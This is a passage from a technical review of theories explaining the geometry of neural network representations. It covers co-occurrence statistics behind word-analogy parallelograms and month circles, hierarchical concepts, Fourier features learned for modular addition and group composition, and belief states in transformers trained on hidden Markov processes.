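Take four equally common words with two attributes: king (royal, male), queen (royal, female), man (not royal, male) and woman (not royal, female). Write r = ±1 for royalty and m = ±1 for gender, and let

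P_ij/(P_iP_j) = (1 + ½r_ir_j)(1 + ½m_im_j).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the PMI is a constant plus 0.55r_ir_j plus 0.55m_im_j. Apart from a constant vector, the PMI matrix's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are the two attributes. Each word's coordinates along them are ±0.74. King minus man and queen minus woman both equal (1.48, 0), so the four words form an exact parallelogram.

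Factorising the ratio itself would give a different result, because multiplying out the product gives an extra term, ¼(r_im_i)(r_jm_j). This term adds a third feature, an interaction between concepts, with one sign for king and woman and the other for queen and man. The two difference vectors then have opposite third coordinates, and their cosine similarity falls to 0.33. This cosine is the measure of abstraction from the section on linear networks. M* is close to the logarithm, so its interaction is weak here and the cosine is 0.87.

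Korchinski and colleagues compared the ratio with its logarithm on Wikipedia, using a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. As predicted, the logarithm gave higher accuracy, which levelled off as they added dimensions. In simulations of the model with eight attributes, the logarithm reached 100% accuracy once the embedding had at least eight dimensions.

The model also explains why analogies can still work without direct evidence. For each relation in turn, Korchinski and colleagues set the PMI of every pair that exemplifies it, such as king and queen, to zero, and analogy accuracy on Wikipedia barely fell. In the model, eight attributes as strong as those above give a vocabulary of 256 words and an eigenvalue of about 140 for each attribute. Erasing every pair that differs only in gender changes one entry per row of the PMI matrix and shifts the eigenvalues by at most 2.1, so the remaining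 pairs still carry the information about gender.

In trained embeddings, the parallelograms are only approximate. Karkada and colleagues (2025) collected the difference vectors for about 30 word pairs in each of several relations, such as verb tenses. The matrix of inner products between these vectors had one large eigenvalue, mostly from the average difference vector, and a band of smaller eigenvalues that looked like noise. They fitted the width of this band by hand, so its resemblance to random noise is weak evidence. The isolated eigenvalue does show that the difference vectors share a direction.

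Adding dimensions first strengthened this shared direction relative to the noise and then weakened it. At high dimensions, the predicted position of the fourth word in an analogy matched its true position much less closely. Accuracy often stayed high anyway, because the competing words had also moved farther away. High accuracy on analogies therefore doesn't show that the four words form a close parallelogram.

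### Months on a circle

Attributes such as the time of year are continuous. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two words for values of such an attribute co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between those values. The pair March and May would then have the same entry in M* as the pair October and December.

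Suppose that four words for the seasons have these entries, in the order winter, spring, summer and autumn:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The matrix is circulant (it has the shifted-row structure described earlier), so its eigenvectors are waves. The constant vector has eigenvalue 1.9, and centring the features removes it. The vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year, and both have eigenvalue 0.9. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), completes two cycles and has eigenvalue 0.3.

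Scaling the yearly waves by the square root of their eigenvalue gives the main coordinates of each season:

- winter (0.67, 0)
- spring (0, 0.67)
- summer (−0.67, 0)
- autumn (0, −0.67)

The months lie on a circle in calendar order. The third coordinate, ±0.27, raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle when they plot the months in three dimensions.

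With n words on a circle, the wave with k cycles has the eigenvalue

λ_k = Σ_m C(m)·cos(2πkm/n),

where C(m) is the entry for words m steps apart. In the Wikipedia counts, C falls roughly exponentially with distance. Slower waves then have larger eigenvalues, so the first two principal components show a circle and later ones add finer ripples.

Years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. Karkada and colleagues derive an equation for the frequencies when M* decays exponentially. If M* falls by a factor of e over half the span of years studied, the first two waves complete about 0.65 and 1.05 cycles. Plotted against each other, they form an open curve, and higher components again add ripples.

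### Comparing the curves with language models

The researchers fitted the decay rate for the predicted curves to the Wikipedia counts, not to the embeddings or the language model. This is stricter than the image comparison described earlier, where the prediction used a kernel from the trained network.

The researchers compared the curves with two kinds of features. They obtained the word embeddings by factorising M* rather than by training, using 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Comparing the curves with these embeddings can therefore test the assumption about distances, but not whether gradient descent finds the predicted solution.

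The other features were the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months lay on a circle and the years on a rippled curve, as predicted. The evidence is plots of the leading principal components and of the inner products between words. The plots clearly resemble the predictions, but they do not measure, as a subspace alignment would, what share of the model's features the theory explains.

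Several departures from the prediction have identifiable causes:

- "May" is also a verb, which distorts its position in the word embeddings, so the researchers left it out when computing the principal components.
- Around the two world wars, the curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks, because many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.
- Gemma reads a year digit by digit and gives similar features to years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935.
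- M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which the simplest version of the theory excludes. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well but usually not their absolute size.

They also plotted the principal components for 48 US states in the word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B, and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns text into vectors. The leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected if co-occurrence depends on geographical distance. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the decay rate by eye and discarded Gemma's first component, which reflected whether a state's name has one token or two.

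### Reading a year from the waves

A linear probe can recover a year from these features by combining waves of different frequencies into a straight line. For words on a circle whose slower waves have larger eigenvalues, Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe on the first r principal components has a squared error of at most

12/(π²(r − 1))

as a share of the variance, in the limit of many words. With 21 components this is 6%. Over the years 1900 to 2020, an error of that size would correspond to about 9 years.

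They tested the predicted rate on word embeddings for these years, fitting each probe to 60 randomly chosen years and testing it on 60 others. The error on the fitted years fell with the number of components roughly as predicted, even though the theorem assumes a circle and years form an open line. The error on the other years peaked when the number of components reached the number of fitted years. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a good probe exists, not that fitting one to a small sample will find it. Penalising large probe weights removed the peak.

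### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The theory attributes the circle to the rates at which months co-occur with each other, so the researchers tested whether it would remain without them. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers actually edited the matrix, setting P_ij equal to P_iP_j for every pair of months, which makes those entries of M* zero. They then kept the top 1,000 of 25,000 dimensions. Apart from "May", which they again left out of the principal components, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products closely resembled the deleted entries.

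The circular arrangement of the months came from their co-occurrences with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. In a matrix containing only the twelve months and ten such seasonal words, the circle still appeared without any co-occurrences between months. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months lost their order. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings varied with the calendar, so the experiment shows that these words are sufficient but doesn't show that any ten words would be.

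In a model with many seasonal words, this robustness follows from the Davis–Kahan theorem. The edit changes at most 144 entries, each by no more than 2, so it cannot move any eigenvalue by more than 24. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so with enough of these words the leading eigenvectors barely change. An embedding that kept every dimension would also reproduce the edit, but the circle remains in a smaller embedding because it discards most of the fine detail.

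The circle therefore does not require months to co-occur with each other in any particular way, as long as many words depend on the season. The experiment used only word embeddings, so it does not show whether a language model trained on edited text would also keep the circle.

### Hierarchies from coarse to fine

Words can also form a hierarchy. An owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measure distance in WordNet, a database that links words by such relations. On average, the entries of M* fall roughly exponentially with this distance. Assuming that each entry depends only on distance, they prove that the main contrasts on a symmetric tree appear from coarse to fine.

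In one of their examples, "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal". "Plant" then branches into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the decay they fitted, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47, and its eigenvector gives every word the same sign. The second eigenvalue is 2.71, and its eigenvector separates the plant branch from the animal branch. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.80, with one eigenvector separating "flower" from "tree" and the other separating "bird" from "fish". The fifth eigenvalue is 1.73, and its eigenvector mainly reflects depth in the hierarchy.

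Because ties and near-ties like these make single eigenvectors untestable, Nava and Wyart measured subspace alignment. They sampled trees of 15 words and compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the exponential decay with those of word embeddings computed from M* and those of Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. Two random five-dimensional subspaces in this setting would have an average alignment of 0.33. Across many hierarchies, both sets of vectors aligned substantially better with the theory than they did with the words shuffled.

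The result challenges an earlier explanation of such hierarchies by Kiho Park and colleagues. They proposed that language models make the difference between a general concept and a more specific one orthogonal to the general concept, so that a model can change an animal from a bird into a fish without making it less of an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same orthogonality in vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula, so the orthogonality is not evidence that the model organised its features for this purpose. They also conclude that function does not drive the geometry, but their comparison does not establish this, because two different causes can produce the same geometry.

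### What the match means for transformers

No theorem discussed so far in this section covers transformer training. Gemma learns to predict the next token from all the preceding ones, so its target depends on whole contexts instead of pairs of words. Its features also pass through many nonlinear layers. Karkada and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that transformers learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. This order of learning is a plausible but unproven explanation for why pairwise counts influence the final features.

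*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses the next-token objective directly. It treats the vector for each context as a free variable, as in the theory of neural collapse, and builds on an earlier result for vanishing weight decay. In this limit, the word and context vectors grow without bound, but their directions come from the singular vectors of a particular matrix. A good approximation to this matrix is a centred table of whether each word ever follows each context in the training text. Unlike M*, it ignores how often the word does so. The approximation is exact only in symmetric cases, and the evidence for it in other cases is experimental.

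On a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the first singular vector of this matrix separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also relate a squared-loss version of the problem to the solvable linear networks, and so predict that training learns the largest singular values first. These results give a similar geometry without assuming a word2vec loss, but they leave out the transformer because the context vectors are free. The earlier result also requires at least as many dimensions as words. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so it falls short by a factor of more than 100.

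Smooth data alone can also produce waves (see the section on comparing features), so the months will lie on a circle whenever the similarity between their features depends only on calendar distance and decreases with it. The circle in Gemma is therefore evidence that the model represents nearby months as similar, but not that it learned this from pairwise counts.

For months, this similarity must come from training. The tokens for March and April are arbitrary symbols, and an untrained network starts with unrelated vectors for them. Twelve points placed on a circle in random order would match the calendar about once in 20 million tries, counting rotations and reflections as matches. Word embeddings contain the same circle even though their training objective involves no calendar arithmetic, so a model can form one without calculating with months.

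Years are a weaker case because Gemma tokenizes them digit by digit. The years 1735 and 1736 share three of their four digits, so even an untrained network might give them related features. Running the same prompts through a network with random weights would show how much of the curve comes from the digits.

A sharper test would be to check whether a language model's curve has kinks at the world wars, as the curve in the word embeddings does. Those kinks come from the text, and a smooth dependence on time would not produce them, so finding them in the language model would be better evidence for the influence of co-occurrence than the curve itself. An even more direct test would be to train language models on texts with different co-occurrence patterns and check whether their features change as M* predicts.

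## Modular addition and group composition

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. You add two numbers, then subtract p if the result is p or more, so 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. A network can learn this as a classification task with p possible answers. It usually receives each number as a vector with a single 1, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes before 4. Trained networks still tend to solve the task with sine and cosine waves, like those behind the circle of months in the previous section.

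### Adding with cosines

The discrete Fourier transform writes any list of p numbers as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the list. For odd p, these waves are a constant and the cosines cos(ωₖx + φₖ), where ωₖ = 2πk/p and k runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2, so p = 5 gives two frequencies besides the constant. Each cosine has its own amplitude and phase φₖ.

To add a and b, a network can give each possible answer c the score

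Σₖ cos(ωₖ(a + b − c)).

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, and elsewhere the waves partly cancel. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency already picks the right answer, but the second widens its lead from 0.69 to 2.5.

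The network also has to form the cosine of a sum from two numbers that enter separately. A hidden unit that squares its input can do this, because the square of a sum contains a product. Suppose a unit computes

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))²

and passes the result to answer c with weight cos(ωc + 2φ). The product inside the square contains cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying by the output weight gives ½cos(ω(a + b − c)), in which φ has cancelled. Most of the other terms still depend on φ, so they cancel between units with different phases. Three units per frequency, with phases of 0°, 60° and 120°, are enough.

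Two error terms remain, ¼cos(ω(2a − c)) and ¼cos(ω(2b − c)), which raise the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. For 3 + 4, the scores for answers 0 to 4 become −0.5, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 and −0.5. Answers 1 and 3 score second highest because they are the remainders of 6 and 8 modulo 5. The correct answer, 2, still scores highest, and larger weights can make the network arbitrarily confident in it.

### The discovery and the margin theorem

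Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on part of the table for operations such as modular addition, and found that accuracy on the held-out pairs could jump long after the networks had memorised the training pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that had shown this delayed jump. The transformer represented the numbers as points on circles and used trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation.

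This shows what one trained network computes, but not why it should be the best solution. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explained this for two-layer networks with squared activations in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. A network's margin is the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the input where this lead is smallest. Larger weights increase every lead, so margins have to be compared with the size of the weights fixed. They proved that in a wide enough network, every maximum-margin solution gives each neuron a single frequency with matching phases and uses every frequency at least once.

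The theorem measures the size of the weights by summing the cubes of the neurons' lengths, whereas ordinary weight decay sums squares. It also describes only the optimum. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out one link to training. When the weights are near zero, cross-entropy is approximately a constant minus the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the average logit, summed over the examples. Early training therefore increases an average margin, which is related to the margin in the theorem but easier to increase.

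That paper is one of five recent attempts to explain how training arrives at the waves. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, predict the order in which a network learns its frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend the theory from addition to other groups. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from statistics of the training data, and Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, follow one model all the way to zero loss. Their settings differ:

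| Paper | Activation | Loss | Starting weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | Square | Squared error | Small, random | All pairs |
| He and colleagues, on addition | Square in most proofs, ReLU in most experiments | Cross-entropy | Small, random | All pairs, except in a test of grokking |
| He and colleagues, on groups | Square | Cross-entropy | Random directions, with a small output scale | All pairs |
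| Wang and colleagues | GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Cross-entropy with weight decay | Small, random | All pairs in the basic theory, 80% in the main experiments |
| Yarotsky and colleagues | None; each unit multiplies its two inputs | Squared error | Random complex numbers, shrinking to zero | All pairs |

### Strong frequencies first

While all weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero and the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron then follows the gradient of its utility, which Kunin and colleagues define as the average product of the neuron's output and the remaining error. As in linear networks, a neuron's direction usually settles before the neuron is large enough to change the loss.

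Alternating gradient flows turn this into a two-step procedure. First, inactive neurons rotate towards directions of higher utility until one reaches a length of about 1 and becomes active. Then the active neurons reduce the loss together until they converge. The remaining error defines a new utility for the inactive neurons, and the procedure repeats, so the loss falls in steps.

For modular addition, the paper allows a more general input. A fixed vector x, shifted cyclically by a places, represents the number a, and the network must output x shifted by a + b places. Frequencies can then differ in strength, meaning the size of x's Fourier coefficient at each frequency. The neuron with the highest utility consists of three cosines at the strongest frequency, one for each input and one for the output, with matching phases. Its utility U is proportional to the cube of that strength. Since the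 neuron's length r obeys dr/dt = 3Ur², it becomes large after about 1/(3Ur₀), where r₀ is its starting length. A neuron at a frequency with half the strength takes eight times as long from the same starting length. Six neurons at one frequency can fit that frequency's part of the target exactly, after which the network learns the next frequency.

The test used p = 20 and an x made of three waves, at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. By the paper's formula, these account for 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial loss. A network with 18 neurons learned them in that order. A simulation of the alternating procedure from the same starting weights closely matched the real training curve. The neurons divided into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group.

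The procedure approximates gradient flow for modular addition. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the two match covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. For modular addition, they also assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

A neuron can also settle on a weaker frequency, contrary to their theorem on utility, which states that only the strongest frequency gives local maxima and would therefore make the order certain. Utility is cubic in the weights. If a neuron is a pure, phase-matched wave at a weaker frequency, moving a small share s of its squared length to the strongest frequency loses about 1.5s of its utility and gains only a multiple of s^1.5, which is smaller when s is small. The pure wave is therefore a local maximum too, and a neuron that starts with enough of the weaker frequency will learn that one. In the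 test, each strength was twice the next, and the resulting eightfold difference in time makes the predicted order likely, so closer strengths would be a harder test.

In the standard task, x has a single 1 and all its frequencies are equally strong, so strength cannot determine the order at all.

### Competition inside a neuron

With equal strengths, the random starting weights decide which frequency a neuron learns. He and colleagues describe how. Their neurons use the same weights for both numbers, and the Fourier transform splits these weights into frequencies. At one frequency, let α and φ be the amplitude and phase of the input weights, let β and ψ be those of the output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the mismatch, which is zero in the solution above. While the weights are small,

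dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D, dβ/dt = pα² cos D, dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two phases require a plus.) No other frequency or neuron appears in these equations, so the frequencies do not affect one another and compete only in how fast they grow.

Under the last equation, the mismatch D shrinks to zero. If α and β start equal, sin D falls in proportion to 1/(R(2R² − 1)), where R is the factor by which β has grown. An initial mismatch of 90° falls to about 4° by the time β has doubled, so the phases line up while the weights are still small. If the mismatch starts above 90°, cos D is negative and the amplitudes shrink until the mismatch falls below 90°.

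Once the phases match, growth accelerates because each frequency's relative growth rate is proportional to its amplitude. Suppose one frequency starts with an amplitude 10% larger than another's, and both have matched phases and the same balance between layers. When the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold. When the larger one has grown a thousandfold, it is about 100 times the size of the other. For frequencies that start with equal amplitudes, He and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate with high probability.

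Each neuron starts from its own random weights, so different neurons end up with different frequencies. In a ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23, all 11 frequencies appeared, and the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. In networks that the researchers built by hand from 128 neurons of fixed size, the loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.029 with four and about 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11.

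The proof covers a short stretch of training in which the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The formula for the final scores, with its secondary peaks at 2a and 2b, assumes that the neurons are spread evenly over frequencies. Training with squared activations also tends to be unstable in practice, because a few neurons with favorable phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output.

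ReLU networks avoid this instability, and the theory seems to apply to them too. Any function is the sum of an even part, which is the same at x and −x, and an odd part, which changes sign. The researchers trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but with x or x³, which have no even part, it fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers.

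They also trained on only 75% of the pairs to study grokking. The network first memorised its training pairs and answered held-out pairs correctly only if it had seen the same two numbers in the other order. Its neurons already had a leading frequency by then, but other frequencies were mixed in. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose as weight decay gradually removed these other frequencies.

### From addition to other groups

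The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an element that changes nothing when combined with another, and an inverse for every element. A group is commutative if the order of combination does not matter. The permutations of three or more objects form a group that is not commutative.

Representations generalise the waves used for modular addition to other groups. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), and it is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. For addition modulo p, the irreducible representations are the complex waves e^(iωₖx), which are 1 × 1 matrices. The group of permutations of three objects has three irreducible representations: the constant 1, the sign of the permutation, and the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and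 reflect a triangle. The Fourier transform of a function on a group has one coefficient matrix for each irreducible representation.

He and colleagues prove that, for every finite group, each neuron almost surely converges from a random start to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The neuron's coefficient matrices for these representations have rank one, and the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. This relation generalises phase matching.

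The proof shows that training moves each neuron uphill on an energy function defined on a sphere. Some unwanted critical points attract only a zero-volume set of starting points. The other unwanted critical points are strict saddles, and a version of the saddle-avoidance theorem for curved surfaces rules out convergence to them from almost every starting point.

The energy function comes from an approximation to the loss that is valid while the outputs are small. To keep them small, training first adjusts the directions of the weights at a small, fixed output scale, and only then increases the scale. For any fixed training time, a small enough scale keeps the real training path close to the approximate one, but for general groups the theorem does not establish how much time is needed.

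Individual neurons often end at a local maximum of their energy rather than the global one. Representations with smaller matrices allow higher energy, so for the permutations of four objects, the sign representation has the global maximum. If every neuron learned it, the network could only distinguish even permutations from odd ones. In experiments, neurons learned the larger representations more often, because more of the length of their random starting weights lies in those representations. As with maximal coding rate reduction, the local optima that training finds are more useful than the global one.

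The stronger results apply only to commutative groups without non-trivial real-valued irreducible representations, such as addition modulo an odd number. For these groups, He and colleagues prove that a wide network spreads its neurons evenly over representations and phases and then computes the correct result for every pair. They also prove that the phases come to match and the leading representation comes to dominate, both at exponential rates. The proof of the first rate assumes that the neuron already has only one representation, and the proof of the second assumes that the phases already match.

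The secondary peaks may explain why even moduli are a problem. If the same formula held for addition modulo 4, both secondary peaks for 0 + 2 would fall on 0 and together would tie with the correct answer. Neither the even spread nor perfect accuracy has been proved for non-commutative groups, though a network did reach 100% accuracy on one such group with 21 elements.

### The Fourier basis from the data

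In the February analysis, the researchers chose the Fourier basis because they already knew trained networks use it. Wang and colleagues derive it from the training data instead. For each value of the first input *a*, they tabulate how often each second input *b* occurs with each answer *c*. With the full addition table, each value of *a* gives a matrix that, up to scale, shifts a list by *a* places. Like the circulant matrix for the seasons, these matrices all have the Fourier waves as eigenvectors. The leading terms of the gradient contain only these matrices, so in the Fourier basis they separate into independent equations, one set for each frequency.

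Simpler statistics cannot predict the answer because, for any fixed a, every answer is equally likely. The terms from the activation's slope at zero therefore drop out, and the leading terms depend on its curvature there. Networks with tanh, which has no curvature at zero, generalised poorly, as the theory predicts. Networks with GELU, ReLU or square activations generalised well with suitable weight decay, although the expansion does not apply to ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

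With weight decay λ, if the phases match and the three amplitudes at one frequency all equal u, then du/dt = Cu² − λu for a constant C, so the frequency grows only if u starts above the threshold λ/C. In experiments with p = 113 and random labels on 10% of the training pairs, networks without weight decay memorised every training label and failed on the held-out pairs. A weight decay of 0.0001 gave almost perfect accuracy on both training and held-out pairs, 0.0005 made the network ignore the wrong labels and generalise, and 0.001 prevented it from learning.

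In the closest test of the theory, Wang and colleagues trained a 50-neuron network on the full table for p = 7 and simulated the equations from the same starting weights, keeping only the leading terms. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simulation gave the same frequency for 93% of these. With three possible frequencies, guessing would be right about a third of the time. The derivation covers the leading terms while weights are small, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout training.

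They also predicted the features for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever the bits differ. The shared eigenvectors are lists of +1s and −1s known as the Hadamard basis, and trained neurons concentrated on them. However, numbers under XOR also form a commutative group, and these lists are its irreducible representations, so group theory predicts the same features. An operation that does not form a group would better test whether the data statistics predict anything that group theory does not.

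### When training reaches zero loss

Yarotsky and colleagues prove that a simpler network converges to a global optimum. Each unit multiplies three complex weights, one each for a, b and c, with no squaring. The target is a p × p × p table with a 1 wherever a + b = c modulo p. The Fourier transform splits this table into p equally strong components, one for each complex wave, including the constant.

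Every pair of a unit and a component has a clock, the time at which the unit would suddenly grow large in that component if nothing else were present. The starting weights determine all these times. As the starting scale shrinks to zero, gradient flow follows a simple rule. Take the clocks in order, and let a unit learn a component if neither is already taken. Suppose three units and three components have these clocks:

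| | Component 0 | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Unit B | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Unit C | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Unit A learns component 1 at time 2. Unit B misses that component at time 3 but learns component 0 at time 4. All later clocks fail until unit C learns component 2 at time 10. The loss falls from 1 to ⅔, ⅓ and 0.

With at least p units, the network learns every component, so the loss reaches zero from almost every initialization. With fewer units, each unit learns one component and the rest of the table stays unlearned. Without unit C, training in the example would stop at a loss of ⅓. In more general problems where the components differ in strength, a narrow network may not learn the strongest ones, so it can end with a higher loss than if it had learned a different set.

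In linear networks, by contrast, learning times depend on the starting weights only through a logarithm. As the starting scale shrinks, random differences between modes therefore matter less, and strength alone determines the order in which they are learned. When three weights are multiplied together, a component's learning time is proportional to 1/(λσg), where λ is its strength, σ the starting scale and g a random factor. Shrinking σ lengthens all times by the same factor, so a weak component with a large g can still be learned first.

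Extra units mainly speed up the end of training. In the limit of large p, a network with exactly p units reduces the loss to 1% only after each unit has passed an average of 99 clocks. With 2p units, the average needed is about four.

The proof lets the starting scale go to zero for a fixed p and does not say how small it must be. It also relies on complex weights, while ordinary networks use real ones. With real weights, the two complex waves of each frequency merge into a block that needs three units. The best possible error for the block is 1 with no units, ¾ with one, ¼ with two and 0 with three, but with two units the network can approach ¼ only if its weights grow without limit. A simulation with p = 5 and seven units showed loss drops of the predicted sizes, with the stages of different blocks interleaved. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this happens in general.

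### One spectrum, two algorithms

A network's Fourier spectrum shows which waves it uses, but not how it combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms for modular addition that both place the numbers on circles. One multiplies waves, so its score for the correct answer does not depend on a − b, while the other's score does. The squaring units above also have this dependence, because their signal has a factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2). Modulo 5 and at the lowest frequency, this factor is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.65 for 3 + 4 and 0.10 for 0 + 2, although all three sums equal 2. Comparing scores for pairs with the same sum therefore distinguishes the two algorithms even when their spectra do not.

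Researchers disagreed similarly about permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks that combine two elements of a group, including the group of 120 permutations of five objects. They concluded that the network uses a representation ρ to turn permutations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), then multiplies these in its hidden layer. In their account, it scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the product ab. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, also found weights concentrated on a few representations, but concluded that the network sorts permutations into classes called cosets.

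A network can use cosets to compose permutations. Let ab mean applying b first and then a. Divide the permutations b into five cosets according to where b sends object 1, and assign each of the five destinations a different number. One input weight is the number for the place where b sends object 1. The other is minus the number for the object that a sends to place 3. The two weights sum to zero exactly when ab sends object 1 to place 3. If the sum is not zero, the network can lower the score of every answer that sends 1 to 3. A pair of ReLU units with opposite signs can carry out this test. With one such test for every pairing of object and place, only the correct permutation receives no penalty.

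These input weights pass every spectral test in this section. Apart from a constant, a function of where b sends object 1 lies entirely in one irreducible representation, the one with 4 × 4 matrices, and its coefficient matrix has rank one. So does the function

f(b) = Σᵢ sᵢ·t(b(i)),

where b(i) is the place to which b sends object i, for almost any choice of the numbers sᵢ and t. The coset weights take at most five different values over the 120 permutations, while a general function of this kind can take 120. The theorem about finite groups allows both, since it establishes the representation and the rank but not which rank-one matrix a neuron learns.

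Separating the two accounts therefore requires examining the individual weights and intervening on the network. Stander and colleagues found that the weights were nearly constant within cosets. The coset algorithm also predicts that reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the cancellation, while reversing both should preserve it. Their interventions of this kind supported the coset account.

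Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. A complete explanation should yield a proof of the network's accuracy that takes less computation than trying every pair. Neither of the earlier explanations alone gave them a useful guarantee. In their own explanation, which combines the two, the network uses the matrices of a representation, but only through a finite set of vectors that the group permutes, which produces the cosets. For permutations of five objects, this explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The guarantee was weaker for the rest, so the explanation may still be incomplete.

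## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

In modular addition, the two input numbers determine the answer. Predicting a sequence such as text is harder because the next token often depends on something that isn't in the sequence, which the network has to infer from earlier tokens. Hidden Markov processes are a simple model of this. A hidden state changes at random from step to step and produces the tokens, which are all the predictor receives. Bayes' rule gives the best possible belief about the hidden state after any sequence, so researchers can calculate these beliefs before they train a network.

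### From a sequence to a point in a triangle

The standard example, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then produces a token. State 1 produces A with probability 0.85 and the other two tokens with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

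An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first two tokens are A and B:

1. Token A has probability 0.85 in state 1 and 0.075 in the others, so the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).
2. The state may then move, which changes the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114).
3. Token B multiplies these numbers by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075. Dividing the results by their sum gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

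In general, token x changes a belief η, written as a row vector, to ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. Entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, moves to state j and produces x.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The sequence BA leads to (0.593, 0.355, 0.052), a different point from the one AB leads to. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Applying these three maps repeatedly produces a fractal, which is the predicted belief-state geometry.

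### What good prediction requires

Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. A process called Random-Random-XOR produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. An observer who knows that a cycle has just begun expects 0 or 1 next with equal probability, whether the first bit was 0 or 1. But if the second bit is 0, the third will equal the first. A predictor that had discarded the first bit could not predict the third.

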